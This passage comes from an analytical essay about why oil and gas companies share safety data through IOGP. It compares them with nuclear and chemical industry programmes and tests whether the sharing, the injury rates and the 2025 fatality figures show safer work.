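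The number of operating members that contributed data rose from 48 in 2020 to 58 in 2023, but IOGP's operating membership also grew, from 58 to 71. The share that contributed barely changed, from 83% to 82%, so the increase doesn't mean that members became more willing to share. More than one operating member in six contributed nothing in each of those years, so joining IOGP does not by itself explain why a company contributes.

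The number of companies is also a poor measure of how much work the data cover. Reported hours rose by 28% in 2023 and by another 26% in 2024. Upstream employment is very unlikely to have grown by 60% in two years, so much of the increase probably came from companies that were new to the data or reported more of their operations than before.

Participation also depends on what data IOGP requests. IOGP and Ipieca, an oil and gas association for environmental and social issues, jointly collect indicators of how well companies manage their workers' health. Only 35 companies from the two associations supplied these for 2024, according to JPT's *IOGP, Ipieca Release 2024 Health Performance Report*.

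### What contributors get that others don't

In its guide to the 2022 data, IOGP told companies that openly sharing accident data is essential if the industry is to eliminate deaths. That is a good reason for the industry to have a shared database, but a weaker one for any single company to contribute, because any company can read the reports for free, whether or not it has contributed.

The economist Mancur Olson analysed this kind of problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and Andrew King and Michael Lenox summarise part of his argument in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). When everyone in a group benefits from something regardless of who contributes, each member is tempted to free ride, which means benefiting without contributing. In a large group, members will do this unless the group can punish them. In a small group, or one with a few very large members,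 one member may value the result enough to contribute more than a fair share. Olson also thought that a large group could keep its members contributing by giving contributors a benefit that others don't get.

A rough calculation shows how much size should matter. Suppose that each extra million hours of data is worth an amount *v* to all the companies together, and that each company's share of this benefit matches its share of the hours worked. A company with *h* million hours, out of a total of *H* million, adds *v* × *h* of value for everyone and gets back only its own share:

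- return to the company = *v* × *h* × (*h* ÷ *H*) = *v* × *h*² ÷ *H*

The return from contributing rises with the square of the company's size. In 2020 ADNOC reported about 400 times as many hours as Cairn Energy, so its return would have been about 160,000 times as large. The work of filling in the forms surely differs by much less. On this reasoning, ADNOC might well contribute for its own benefit, but Cairn would have done better to download the report without contributing.

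Cairn contributed anyway, and so did many other small companies. Fifteen companies supplied 85% of the hours in 2020, roughly what we would expect from Olson's argument. But the other 33 averaged fewer than 12 million hours each, under half a percent of the total, and none of them could have noticed its own data's effect on the worldwide averages. Either contributing requires almost nothing of these companies, or they get something that the calculation leaves out, or somebody is pressing them to take part.

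Data are scarcer from some places than from others. Where only two members operate in a country, either can prevent IOGP from publishing figures for that country by not contributing, because IOGP won't publish one company's results alone. A company that wants a local comparison therefore has to contribute its own data. Olson's argument predicts cooperation in a group this small.

Contributions to the worldwide benchmark are harder to explain, since a company can use it without contributing. Skerry Oil, the invented company, could calculate its injury rates using IOGP's free guide and see where it would have ranked without submitting any data. The editable versions of the data don't seem to be a reward for contributing either, since IOGP offers them to members who log in, which would include members that gave nothing.

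The remaining benefits of contributing are smaller. A contributor gets its figures checked, while a company that doesn't take part has to check its own. Its data also helps make the averages more representative of the kind of work it does. And its name appears in the annual report, so governments, customers and other members can see that it took part.

Hawkes, the former safety director, gives Project Safira as an example of how members use the combined data. IOGP started the project in 2016, after the fatal accident rate had risen two years in a row, to look for ways to prevent deaths in process safety events, air accidents and vehicle crashes. However, companies that had contributed nothing could use the project's published advice as freely as those that had contributed.

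### The overlap with legally required reports

Small benefits may be enough if contributing takes little extra work, and companies already record much of the data. For example, US federal rules require most onshore employers to log deaths, injuries that lead to time off or restricted duties, and injuries that need more than first aid. These are close to IOGP's four classes. Managers want the same figures anyway. A company still has to collect its contractors' hours and injuries, count offshore hours IOGP's way and complete a set of forms for each country, but it rarely has to investigate anything it would otherwise ignore.

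The gaps in the data fit this explanation. Every contributor reports deaths and lost work day cases, which it would normally record anyway. Much of the data lacks the number of days of restricted work, probably because many companies had no other use for the figure and didn't collect it in IOGP's form. Embarrassment is a less likely reason, since these companies still report deaths. The low response on the health indicators may have a similar cause, since they measure how developed and widespread a company's health programmes are, which a company can't look up in its accident log.

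Contributing to IOGP doesn't excuse a company from any legally required reports, so the overlap with those reports makes contributing less work but doesn't add a benefit. Although governments have many figures of their own, companies may still need IOGP's for their wider coverage. The International Regulators' Forum (2019) had offshore safety regulators from 11 countries as members that year. These regulators compile incident data using common definitions, according to *International offshore safety performance data* (2010), a post on the blog Bud's Offshore Energy. The post lists dependence on voluntary submissions as a weakness of most other data sets. The Forum's data have the authority of regulators behind them but cover only offshore work in its members' waters. IOGP's data for 2023 covered onshore and offshore work in 92 countries, so a company with wells in Iraq or Nigeria can find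 comparisons there that the Forum doesn't offer.

Legal risk may be the larger drawback. IOGP's *Playing by the rules and helping to define them* reports that at a meeting of the Forum in Aberdeen, several regulators complained that companies shared too little useful data on safety and well control, often because of "perceived legal issues". Those at the meeting generally thought airlines did much better. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration had given airlines confidence that they could be candid without ending up in court.

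Oil and gas companies have no such assurance when they report to IOGP. This may help explain why they readily report the number of deaths and hours worked but sometimes describe how a person died in too little detail for IOGP's analysts to use. A lawyer can do far less with a number under a code than with an account of what went wrong. No company has given this as its reason, and a safety officer in a hurry can also write a thin account.

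IOGP's chief executive, Henley, recalled that members decided early on not to compete in safety, which would remove another reason to withhold data. The way operators use contractors makes his claim more plausible, because the same drilling firm may work for Skerry this year and for a rival the next. If the rival learns from Skerry's accident how to keep its crews clear of falling pipe, some of those workers will bring the habit back to Skerry's rigs. Skerry also loses little competitive advantage by sharing crane practices, which are unlikely to decide which company finds the most oil. These arguments are also inferences from how the industry works, and they apply better to ordinary injuries than to a well design that a company regards as its own technology.

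### When one company's accident hurts its rivals

A company may also contribute because outsiders judge the whole industry by its worst members. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards among themselves, since an accident at the worst-run plant could close even the best-run one. Joseph Rees gives the best-known account in *Hostages of each other* (1994), which draws on more than one hundred interviews. The title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

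After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, an executive at Exxon's rival Amoco described his company's position in similar terms: "We were doing fine until Exxon spilled all that oil". Michael Barnett and Andrew King quote him alongside the nuclear chairman in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling by all operators for several months, including those with no connection to the well.

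According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the presidential commission on that accident concluded that nuclear companies had created INPO out of self-interest. The commission argued that the oil industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, also depended on its "lowest-performing members". Companies in both industries need government permission to operate, and they can lose it because of another company's mistake.

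Barnett and King tried to measure this effect in the chemical industry. For 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, they followed the share prices of other companies with chemical operations over the next five days. Their full sample had 735 companies. They compared accidents before and after the December 1984 leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Before the leak, an accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. In the five years after the leak, the loss was about 1.1%.

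After that the loss became negligible. The change coincided with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme the industry's main trade association had started in 1989. The programme seems to have worked largely by reassuring people. Companies gave thousands of plant tours and talked to local officials, so investors may have had less reason to fear that one member's accident would turn the public against the whole industry. Barnett and King didn't measure this communication directly, and their models explain only one or two percent of the movement in share prices. Still, the study is some of the best evidence that companies have money at stake in each other's accidents.

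Non-members of Responsible Care got as much protection as members, so a company could let others pay for the tours and still benefit from calmer investors. Shared reputation therefore does not solve Olson's problem. For IOGP, it explains why oil companies as a group would want outsiders to see a serious safety record, but any one of them could abstain and share the credit. Barnett and King do not settle why chemical companies took part anyway. They mention a suggestion that large companies pressured their suppliers to join, but only a few anecdotes support it.

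The nuclear companies could deal with free riders more directly. King and Lenox point out that there were few nuclear companies, that regulation limited competition among them, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed INPO. INPO twice gave its findings about a company to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

IOGP has no equivalent enforcer. Its members answer to dozens of governments, none of which has made contributing to IOGP a condition of drilling. The "hostages" argument describes fairly well what oil companies have to lose, but the nuclear experience is weak evidence that they would cooperate without an enforcer.

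### What happened in Responsible Care

Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations impose them on members only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe or untrustworthy. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was a clear case. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

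Responsible Care is a useful comparison for IOGP because it also relied on companies to report on themselves. The American association required every member to adopt codes covering more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for results. Companies assessed their own progress and submitted findings signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

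King and Lenox asked whether the programme made its members cleaner. They used the emissions that 3,606 US plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. The law required non-members to report too, so King and Lenox could compare companies that joined with companies that stayed out. Nobody can make this comparison with IOGP's data, because the companies that stay out supply none.

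They first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Next they predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and type of product. The gap between actual and predicted emissions showed how dirty a plant was for its size and business. Finally, they combined the results for each company's plants and compared how members and non-members changed from year to year.

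The companies that joined in 1990 were larger, more focused on chemicals and better known than those that didn't. King and Lenox measured how well known they were by asking business students whether they recognised each company's name or brands. Members were also dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business. This makes sense if companies joined for protection, since large, well-known polluters have the most to fear from campaigners and regulators.

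After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared companies with their own earlier records, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed them down. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members were still getting cleaner.

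A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), found a worse result. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used a statistical method meant to account for companies choosing whether to join. It reports that plants owned by members had, on average, 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by others.

The programme had better results for accidents than for pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that it helped to prevent accidents serious enough to kill someone or put at least three people in hospital. One possible reason for the difference is that pollution mostly affects people outside the plant, while an explosion kills the company's own workers and stops production. If so, voluntary programmes should work better for worker safety,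 which is IOGP's subject, than the pollution results alone suggest.

The chemical association eventually added outside inspections and a system for disciplining companies that fell short. Andrew King describes these changes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* and writes that later research seems to show better results. But he credits his own study with prompting the changes, so he is not a neutral judge of how well they worked.

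Responsible Care asked companies to change how they ran their plants, whereas IOGP's data programme asks only for information, so contributors have less to fake. The closest equivalent to token participation would be leaving out some injuries. King and Lenox also argue that a common programme can work as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. This warning applies more directly to IOGP, whose codes have a similar effect. A company with a poor record can tell a government that it contributes to the industry's safety data, and the government would have to work through IOGP's tables to find out how that company did.

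IOGP's committees see codes instead of company names, which also limits how much members can press each other to improve. King and Lenox note that it is embarrassing for a lagging company when its chief executive sees its results beside everyone else's, even in private. IOGP's members can't easily use its coded data to embarrass a company over its injury rate, but they can see when a company is missing from the list of contributors. Peer pressure could therefore explain why a company as small as Cairn submits its figures, although no company has described being pressed in this way.

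### Regulators ask for more

In 2018 the International Regulators' Forum called on the boards of oil and gas companies to make sharing safety data a priority. That June it helped hold a conference in Aberdeen marking 30 years since the fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. Almost 700 people attended, according to OEUK's *Key safety conference to open* (2018).

A year later, the International Regulators' Forum repeated its "call to action" to industry associations and individual companies. Its priorities included learning and sharing knowledge across the industry. The Forum added that it was working out its next steps "to best influence industry". The pressure has continued since then, and at the 2024 meeting in Dublin, industry associations reported back on what the Forum had asked of them (International Regulators' Forum, 2024).

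These calls came more than thirty years after IOGP began collecting data, so they can't explain why it started. They also suggest that outside pressure had not produced as much sharing as regulators wanted. Companies also took some steps without waiting for instructions. In May 2018, a month before the Aberdeen conference, IOGP pledged money and support to HeliOffshore, a helicopter safety organisation whose plans included sharing and jointly analysing flight data. Fawaz Bitar, a senior BP executive who chaired IOGP's management committee, was among those present (HeliOffshore, 2018).

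Companies might also share data to avoid stricter laws. IOGP represents them before governments, and a long public record of injuries helps it argue that its members take safety seriously. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on a whole industry rather than on single companies. But no IOGP member appears to have said that it contributes for this reason. Companies also already have to report serious accidents in most of the places where they work, so the laws they hoped to avoid would have to be new kinds of regulation.

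### Which explanation fits the record

If sharing mainly pays for itself, different companies should take part than if outside pressure keeps it going.

| | If sharing pays for itself | If outside pressure sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Companies that already keep good records and want comparisons, whether or not the public knows them | Large, well-known companies, and those that regulators or campaigners watch closely |
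| Who abstains | Companies for which the paperwork or legal risk outweighs the benefits | Little-known companies and those that answer to few outsiders |
| What happens when attention fades | Contributions continue | Fewer companies contribute, or they send less |

ADNOC, the largest contributor in 2020, fits the first explanation better. It is a state company, so it has less to fear from hostile regulators or shareholders than a company like BP. The many small contributors also count against a simple version of the pressure explanation, since few people could name them. Neither point is decisive. BP and other foreign companies hold stakes in ADNOC's fields and may expect it to follow IOGP's practices, and a small company may depend on a single government for all its licences.

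Outsiders cannot check whether IOGP members that contribute data have worse safety records than those that abstain. They can identify the abstainers by comparing IOGP's membership with its list of contributors, but they cannot see the abstainers' injury rates. King and Lenox made a similar comparison for Responsible Care and found that members had worse records than non-members.

A poor safety record doesn't stop every company from contributing data. The company with the highest lost time injury rate in 2020, about 30 times the average, still submitted its figures. It might not have done so if IOGP had published its name beside them.

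The timing is also ambiguous. IOGP's first data are from 1985, before Piper Alpha, Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon, so none of these can have prompted the original system. Earlier disasters could have, such as the 1980 capsizing of the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed workers in the Norwegian North Sea, which killed 123 people. Members have since kept contributing through years with no major disaster, and the share of operating members that contributed was almost the same in 2023 as in 2020, more than a decade after Deepwater Horizon. The practice no longer seems to need a crisis to sustain it. But regulators were still asking for more sharing during those years, so the record doesn't include a period without that pressure.

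Disasters seem to have influenced what companies share. IOGP (2025) traces the industry's work on process safety indicators to "a number of major incidents", and IOGP set up its well control database after Montara and Deepwater Horizon. But we would expect this under either explanation, because a blowout angers the public and also shows every other operator that it knows too little about blowouts.

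Who can read the results is a better clue to what companies want from them. Data must be public to reassure outsiders, but members can learn from data shared only among themselves. IOGP gives its annual injury rates to anyone who asks, but only employees of member companies can see the full results of its review of well control incidents. At first it restricted the well control lessons in the same way. Companies that cared only about their reputation would have had little reason to build a database that outsiders couldn't read, so they probably shared at least this information in order to learn. The published average injury rates could serve either purpose.

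## Whether the sharing has made oil and gas work safer

If oil companies learn from each other's accidents, fewer of their workers should die. JPT reported an announcement by Steve Norton, then IOGP's safety director, that the fatal accident rate (FAR) had fallen by more than 90% between 1985 and 2024. The 2024 rate was 0.77 deaths per 100 million hours worked, so the 1985 rate must have been above 7.7. At that rate, at least 320 people would have died in the hours that members reported for 2024, instead of the 32 who did.

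Sharing could also plausibly have helped by informing safety rules that companies then adopted. Norton told HSE Review (2025) that the Life-Saving Rules and the Process Safety Fundamentals, which analysts drew from members' accounts of fatal accidents, are the most widely adopted of IOGP's recommended practices.

### Why the fall does not show that sharing worked

A fair test would compare companies that shared data with similar companies that did not, but IOGP has no figures from companies that don't share. Even with those figures, the comparison would probably understate any benefit, since companies that don't share can also use the published reports and rules. IOGP's data also begin in 1985, so they cannot show whether the death rate was already falling before companies started pooling their figures.

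Regulation changed greatly over those forty years. After the Piper Alpha fire, Britain made offshore operators explain to a regulator how they would control major hazards. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, US offshore rules did not require companies to investigate their own accidents. Operators now must, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the third volume of its investigation into the disaster. Technology changed too, and on newer rigs machines handle much of the pipe that crews used to move by hand. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) covers technological, regulatory and organisational changes as possible influences on risk in the Gulf of Mexico since 2010. Any of these changes could have saved lives without IOGP.

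The companies behind the figures changed as well. The table covers the ten years to 2025, using rates and hours from IOGP's draft report.

| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Fatal incidents | Deaths | FAR | TRIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,896 | 29 | 50 | 1.73 | 1.03 |
| 2017 | 2,999 | 30 | 33 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| 2018 | 3,066 | 27 | 31 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 2019 | 3,038 | 22 | 25 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
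| 2020 | 2,544 | 12 | 14 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 2021 | 2,679 | 15 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 2022 | 2,579 | 29 | 33 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| 2023 | 3,291 | 17 | 27 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 2024 | 4,159 | 21 | 32 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 2025 | 3,852 | 40 | 52 | 1.35 | 0.75 |

Only 43 companies contributed data for 2016, and the hours they reported were 22% below the 2015 total, according to IOGP's *New safety data shows need for Life-Saving Rules*. By 2023 there were 58 contributors, and reported hours rose by 28% that year and 26% in 2024.

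Much of the new work was in the Middle East, which accounted for 20% of the hours worked in 2022 and 32% in 2025. Members there report few injuries per hour, so the extra hours lowered the worldwide TRIR, which fell from 0.90 to 0.75 over those three years. If each region had kept its 2022 share of the hours, the 2025 rate would have been about 0.87, compared with 0.89 for 2022 calculated the same way. Nearly all of the apparent improvement therefore came from a change in which work the figures covered.

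The FAR's long fall is much too large for a shift like this to explain, but the fall had stalled even before 2025. The five-year average, which smooths out luck, was 1.72 for 2012 to 2016 and 0.86 for 2017 to 2021. It was barely lower for 2020 to 2024, at 0.83.

### The 2025 results

In 2025 the number of deaths rose from 32 to 52. Hours worked fell by 7%, so the FAR rose by 75%, to its highest level since 2016. But the TRIR fell by 6%, according to Frost. (The draft report put the fall at 7%.)

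The two rates diverged most onshore, where the TRIR fell from 0.73 to 0.61 while the FAR more than doubled, from 0.56 to 1.34. Offshore, the TRIR rose from 1.04 to 1.20 and the FAR barely changed. Explosions, fires and burns killed 6 people, down from 13 the year before. But dropped objects killed 8, up from 1, and deaths during maintenance, inspection and testing rose from 3 to 14.

Chance could explain some of this, because fatal incidents are rare enough for their number to vary a lot even when the danger stays the same. There were 21 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, or 61 in all. Suppose that an hour of work was equally dangerous in both years. Since 2025 had 48% of the hours, each incident had a 48% chance of falling in that year:

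- expected incidents in 2025 = 61 × 3,852 ÷ (4,159 + 3,852) ≈ 29
- standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from this = √(61 × 0.48 × 0.52) ≈ 3.9

The actual number was almost 11 (2.7 standard deviations) above the expected number. A gap at least this large, in either direction, has a probability of about 1%.

The calculation uses incidents rather than deaths because it assumes that each event is independent. Deaths often aren't, since one explosion can kill several people. Frost notes that three accidents in the industry in about five weeks of 2026, involving a lifeboat, a process safety event and a helicopter, killed 30 people. Those 30 deaths provide only three pieces of evidence about how dangerous the work is. IOGP reported that deaths among its members fell from 50 in 2016 to 33 in 2017. A test that treated those deaths as independent would find that chance produces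 such a fall only about one time in twenty. But fatal incidents rose from 29 to 30 over the same period, which gives no sign that the work became safer.

For 2025 the choice matters less. Treating the 84 deaths of 2024 and 2025 as independent gives a probability of about 1.5%.

A larger problem is that nobody would have tested 2025 if its results had been ordinary. Even if the danger had never changed, there would be roughly a one in three chance that at least one of the 40 year-to-year changes since 1985 would look as unusual as this. 2024 was also a good year, which makes 2025 look worse by comparison. At the average rate for 2016 to 2024, members would have had about 29 fatal incidents in 2025, and a test against those nine years gives a probability of about 6%. Per hour worked, 2022 had slightly more fatal incidents than 2025.

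Testing all ten years at once avoids having to pick one. If the risk per hour had been constant, the number of fatal incidents would vary as much as it does in the table less than 1% of the time. So something other than luck probably changed during the decade. It could have been the danger of the work, but also which companies reported or how completely they reported.

Most of the rise in 2025 was in Asia and Australasia, where fatal incidents went from 2 to 15. In the rest of the world they went from 19 to 25, an increase that could easily be chance. Reported hours in Asia and Australasia grew by more than half in 2024 and fell by a tenth in 2025, so the work covered there was changing. IOGP's draft does not explain the jump. Changes in each region's share of the hours can't explain it either, because if every region had kept its 2024 death rate, the worldwide FAR for 2025 would have been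 0.76.

### Fewer injuries and more deaths elsewhere

The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA) represents companies that lay pipelines, run dive teams and install equipment at sea. Its 2025 results look similar, according to MarineLink's *Offshore Safety* (2026). Over 1.02 billion hours of work by 167 companies, the TRIR fell from 1.10 to 0.98, but deaths rose from three to seven and the FAR rose from 0.30 to 0.69.

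These figures add little evidence that the work became deadlier. If the risk had not changed, ten deaths over two years of about equal hours would still split at least as unevenly as three and seven about a third of the time. IMCA's members also work for oil companies, so both associations may have counted some of the same deaths.

The fall in injuries is less likely to be due to chance, since there were about a thousand cases a year. But IMCA's members also filed about 20% fewer safety observations (short reports of safe or unsafe behaviour) per hour worked, and IMCA doesn't know why. If crews had become less willing to report in general, some injuries could have gone unrecorded too.

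IMCA gave no details for four of the seven deaths, so other companies can't learn from those four. It concluded that companies should stop judging safety mainly by how often people are hurt and look at how well they control the hazards most likely to kill.

IOGP had seen the same pattern before. Its members' injury rates fell between 2014 and 2016 while the FAR rose, as JPT reported. The likely reason is that the most common injuries have different causes from most deaths, so a company could reduce injuries without reducing deaths. In 2025, slips and trips on level ground caused 195 of the 916 injuries that kept people off work, but no deaths. Land transport caused 22 of those injuries and 10 deaths.

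### Deepwater Horizon's good record

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig lost control of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 people and injured 17. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, executives were visiting the rig at the time, partly to celebrate its excellent TRIR. The trade magazine ISHN reported that David Michaels, then head of the US workplace safety agency, said the rig was receiving a plaque on the day of the explosion for seven years without a lost-time injury.

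BP's managers were watching similar numbers. The company's 2009 safety figures for the Gulf showed no deaths, low injury rates and 11 high potential incidents, only one of which concerned process safety. BP also had headings for overdue equipment inspections and for completed assessments of major accident risks, but no numbers under them. Its vice president for drilling in the Gulf had cost targets in his performance contract but none for process safety. After the blowout, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told staff that the accident was "a terrible exception" to an improving safety record.

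The Chemical Safety Board lists several other disasters at sites with good injury records. A Phillips chemical plant had worked several million hours without a lost-time injury before explosions killed 23 people there in 1989. In 2004, BP's chief executive praised the Texas City refinery for its "best year ever" in safety, and an explosion there killed 15 people in March 2005. The Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award a few weeks before a fire and explosion killed seven people there in 2010.

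These cases show that a low injury rate doesn't rule out a disaster. They can't show that a low rate makes one more likely, because the Board chose them for having ended in disaster, and many sites with low rates have never had one. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains that large accidents can have many causes that are mostly unrelated to what workplace safety programmes try to control. Gloves and handrails, for example, prevent injuries but don't help a crew notice that gas is entering a well.

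IOGP's statistics have the same weakness when people use them to judge the risk of a disaster, but they are better than the figures that misled BP because they include contractors. Michaels said that BP's own fatality rate was still zero the day after the Texas City explosion because everyone killed was a contractor. IOGP would have counted those deaths if the contractors had been upstream workers.

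### Counting releases as well as injuries

IOGP responds to this criticism mainly by counting process safety events separately. An unplanned release counts as Tier 1 if it has serious consequences, such as a death, an injury that keeps someone off work or a costly fire, or if more than a set amount of a hazardous material escapes within an hour. Tier 2 uses lower thresholds, so it includes smaller leaks.

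The 2025 results show why this is useful. Fewer people died in process safety events than in 2024, but the number of Tier 1 events was unchanged, and Frost warned that these could easily have killed more people. A manager who saw only the number of deaths might have concluded that the danger had fallen.

Since 2014, a group of process safety engineers and data specialists has checked the submissions each year and labelled where and how each release occurred. JPT's *Analysis of Process Safety Data Aims To Keep People Alive* reports that, in the group's analysis of the first five years, fatal events tended to have different causes from events that harmed the environment. A company that focused on preventing oil spills could therefore miss the failures most likely to kill its workers. This finding is a gain from sharing, since few companies could have seen the difference in their own records.

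However, participation is voluntary, and IOGP warns that the process safety data may not represent the whole upstream industry. The two tiers also count only releases that have already happened. Before the blowout, the Deepwater Horizon's crew needed to know how well they were detecting kicks, which are flows of oil, gas or water into a well from the surrounding rock. The rig had a kick on 8 March, six weeks before the blowout. The Chemical Safety Board recommends tracking the number of kicks and how quickly crews respond to them. IOGP's well control database includes some of this information, and in 2025 IOGP was also preparing guidance on early warning signs for process safety.

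### How far one company can trust its TRIR

Some researchers think the TRIR is unreliable even as a measure of ordinary injuries. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) examined 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies, including some that worked in oil and gas. They built models from each company's past TRIR and tested how well these predicted later results. The best model succeeded in only 2–4% of trials, so they called the TRIR 96–98% random. A company needed at least 100 months of data before its record was much use for predicting its future results. They also found no link between changes in the TRIR and deaths.

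The study's total of 3.26 trillion hours worked cannot be right, because ten companies would have needed more than 100 million full-time workers to reach it in 15 years. Deaths are rare, so the study could also have missed a weak link between injuries and deaths. The summary "96–98% random" is imprecise too, because failing to predict a result does not show that luck produced it.

The rest of the argument is arithmetic and doesn't depend on those records. If injuries happen independently at a steady average rate, the yearly number will vary by chance, and smaller numbers will vary proportionally more. Hallowell and colleagues measure the TRIR per 200,000 hours, so a rate of 1.00 in their study equals 5.00 in IOGP's figures. They calculate that a company would need about 300 million hours of work to estimate a rate of 1.00 to within 0.05.

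Skerry Oil, the invented company, had a TRIR of 0.90 when the average was 0.70. The study's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 1.42 for Skerry's 18 injuries in 20 million hours. Skerry could be safer than average or twice as dangerous, and its managers can't tell which from one year's figures.

Even the largest contributors have only moderately precise rates. If ADNOC's TRIR were 0.75, its 277 million hours in 2020 would give a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. The pooled rate is much more precise, with a margin of about 0.03 for 2025. So the criticism mostly affects comparisons between individual companies, which are a main use of the data. Hallowell and colleagues accept that the TRIR can be useful for comparing whole industries over long periods.

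Pooling data reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct for differences in what companies record. In 2025, members reported a TRIR of 2.67 in Norway and 0.06 in China, but oil workers in Norway are very unlikely to be injured at more than 40 times the rate of those in China. Over the five years to 2025, Europe's TRIR was about five times the Middle East's, but its FAR was less than half the Middle East's. IOGP's draft acknowledges "little if any correlation" between death rates and injury rates across regions. Differences in the kind of work may explain part of this, but companies in some countries probably record most deaths and leave out many minor injuries.

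The individual results for 2025 raise the same suspicion. The company coded LL had a TRIR of 0.20 but a FAR of 3.33, so it reported about six recordable injuries for each death, compared with an average of 53 across all companies. Company LL may have been unlucky, but under-reporting would produce the same figures.

IOGP's newer measure, which combines deaths with injuries that cause permanent impairment, avoids some of these problems. A lost hand is hard to misreport as a first-aid case, and it is more likely than a sprained ankle to come from a danger that could have killed someone. But such injuries are much rarer than ordinary ones, so a single company's rate will be even less precise. No measure counts events that are both common enough to give one company a reliable yearly rate and serious enough to reflect the dangers that kill people.

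### Breaches of the Life-Saving Rules

Most of the deaths that remain come from familiar dangers, which we might not expect if the industry had learned from its shared accounts. In each year since IOGP published the current Life-Saving Rules in 2018, between 75% and 93% of fatal incidents involved a breach of at least one rule, according to Frost. In 2025 the figure was 85%, or 34 of the 40 fatal incidents. Twelve of those 34 involved a breach of the rule about staying out of the line of fire, compared with three in 2024.

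These percentages don't mean the rules have failed. Nobody counts the times a worker followed a rule and lived. The rules also cover most of the ways oil workers die, so breaches would make up a large share of fatal incidents even if the rules prevented many others.

Still, the share of fatal incidents that involve breaches should fall if the rules are working better each year. Suppose 85 of 100 fatal incidents involve breaches. If better compliance prevented half of those 85, about 43 of the remaining 58 incidents would involve breaches, or 74%. The actual share was 76% in 2023, 86% in 2024 and 85% in 2025. There is no sign of a large improvement, though a modest one would be hard to see with so few incidents a year.

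The rate of fatal incidents fell after 2018, from 0.96 per 100 million hours in 2016 to 2018 to 0.70 in 2019 to 2025. This could be because the rules saved lives, because the earlier downward trend continued for a while, or because safer companies joined the data.

Companies don't seem to regard their own failure to learn as much of a problem. They can list "failure to report/learn from events" as a causal factor when they submit a fatal incident, but they did so for only nine of the 242 fatal incidents in the ten years to 2025. They listed inadequate hazard identification or risk assessment 87 times. In 2025 they didn't list failure to learn at all, although Frost found that similar incidents had happened before in every one of that year's cases. Companies may think the label applies only to their own earlier accidents, or they may prefer not to admit the failure in writing.

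IOGP has responded by working harder to get companies to apply what they already know. In 2021 it published checklists for crews to go through at the worksite just before starting a job. Frost says the association now wants its guidance to reach more frontline workers, but warns against giving them so many controls that they lose sight of the important ones. The main difficulty is therefore inside companies, where an association that only collects and publishes information has little control.

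### Whether an alert reaches the crew

The Deepwater Horizon blowout is a rare case where we can trace a warning from an accident months earlier to the people who needed it. Transocean owned both the Deepwater Horizon and the Sedco 711, a rig working for Shell in the North Sea. The Sedco's crew had tested a barrier in a well and trusted it so completely that they explained away signs that it was failing. The incident delayed work by 11 days and cost about €5.2 million. Shell completed an investigation report by late January 2010.

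Transocean then wrote two advisories. The North Sea version described misplaced faith in a tested barrier, unclear procedures and weak risk assessments. The Gulf of Mexico version, dated 5 April, called the incident only a "well control event" and described changes to a manual, but it did warn crews against becoming complacent after a well passed its test.

The Deepwater Horizon's crew never received the advisory. The manager who should have forwarded it was on holiday, and his stand-in didn't forward it either. Transocean had also posted it on its internal document system, but only employees who had signed up for notifications would have known it was there. Fifteen days after the advisory's date, the crew misread a pressure test and missed signs that oil and gas were entering the well.

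The advisory might not have prevented the disaster. The Chemical Safety Board criticises both versions for not addressing why the Sedco's crew had explained away the evidence, and a general reminder to stay alert may not change much. Even so, the warning did not get from one rig to another with the same owner, where neither rivalry nor fear of a competitor's lawyers was an obstacle. The Board points out more generally that people have to think of searching a database, emails can sit unread, and too many messages hide the urgent ones. IOGP's old email service and the Toolbox library that replaced it are each open to at least one of these problems.

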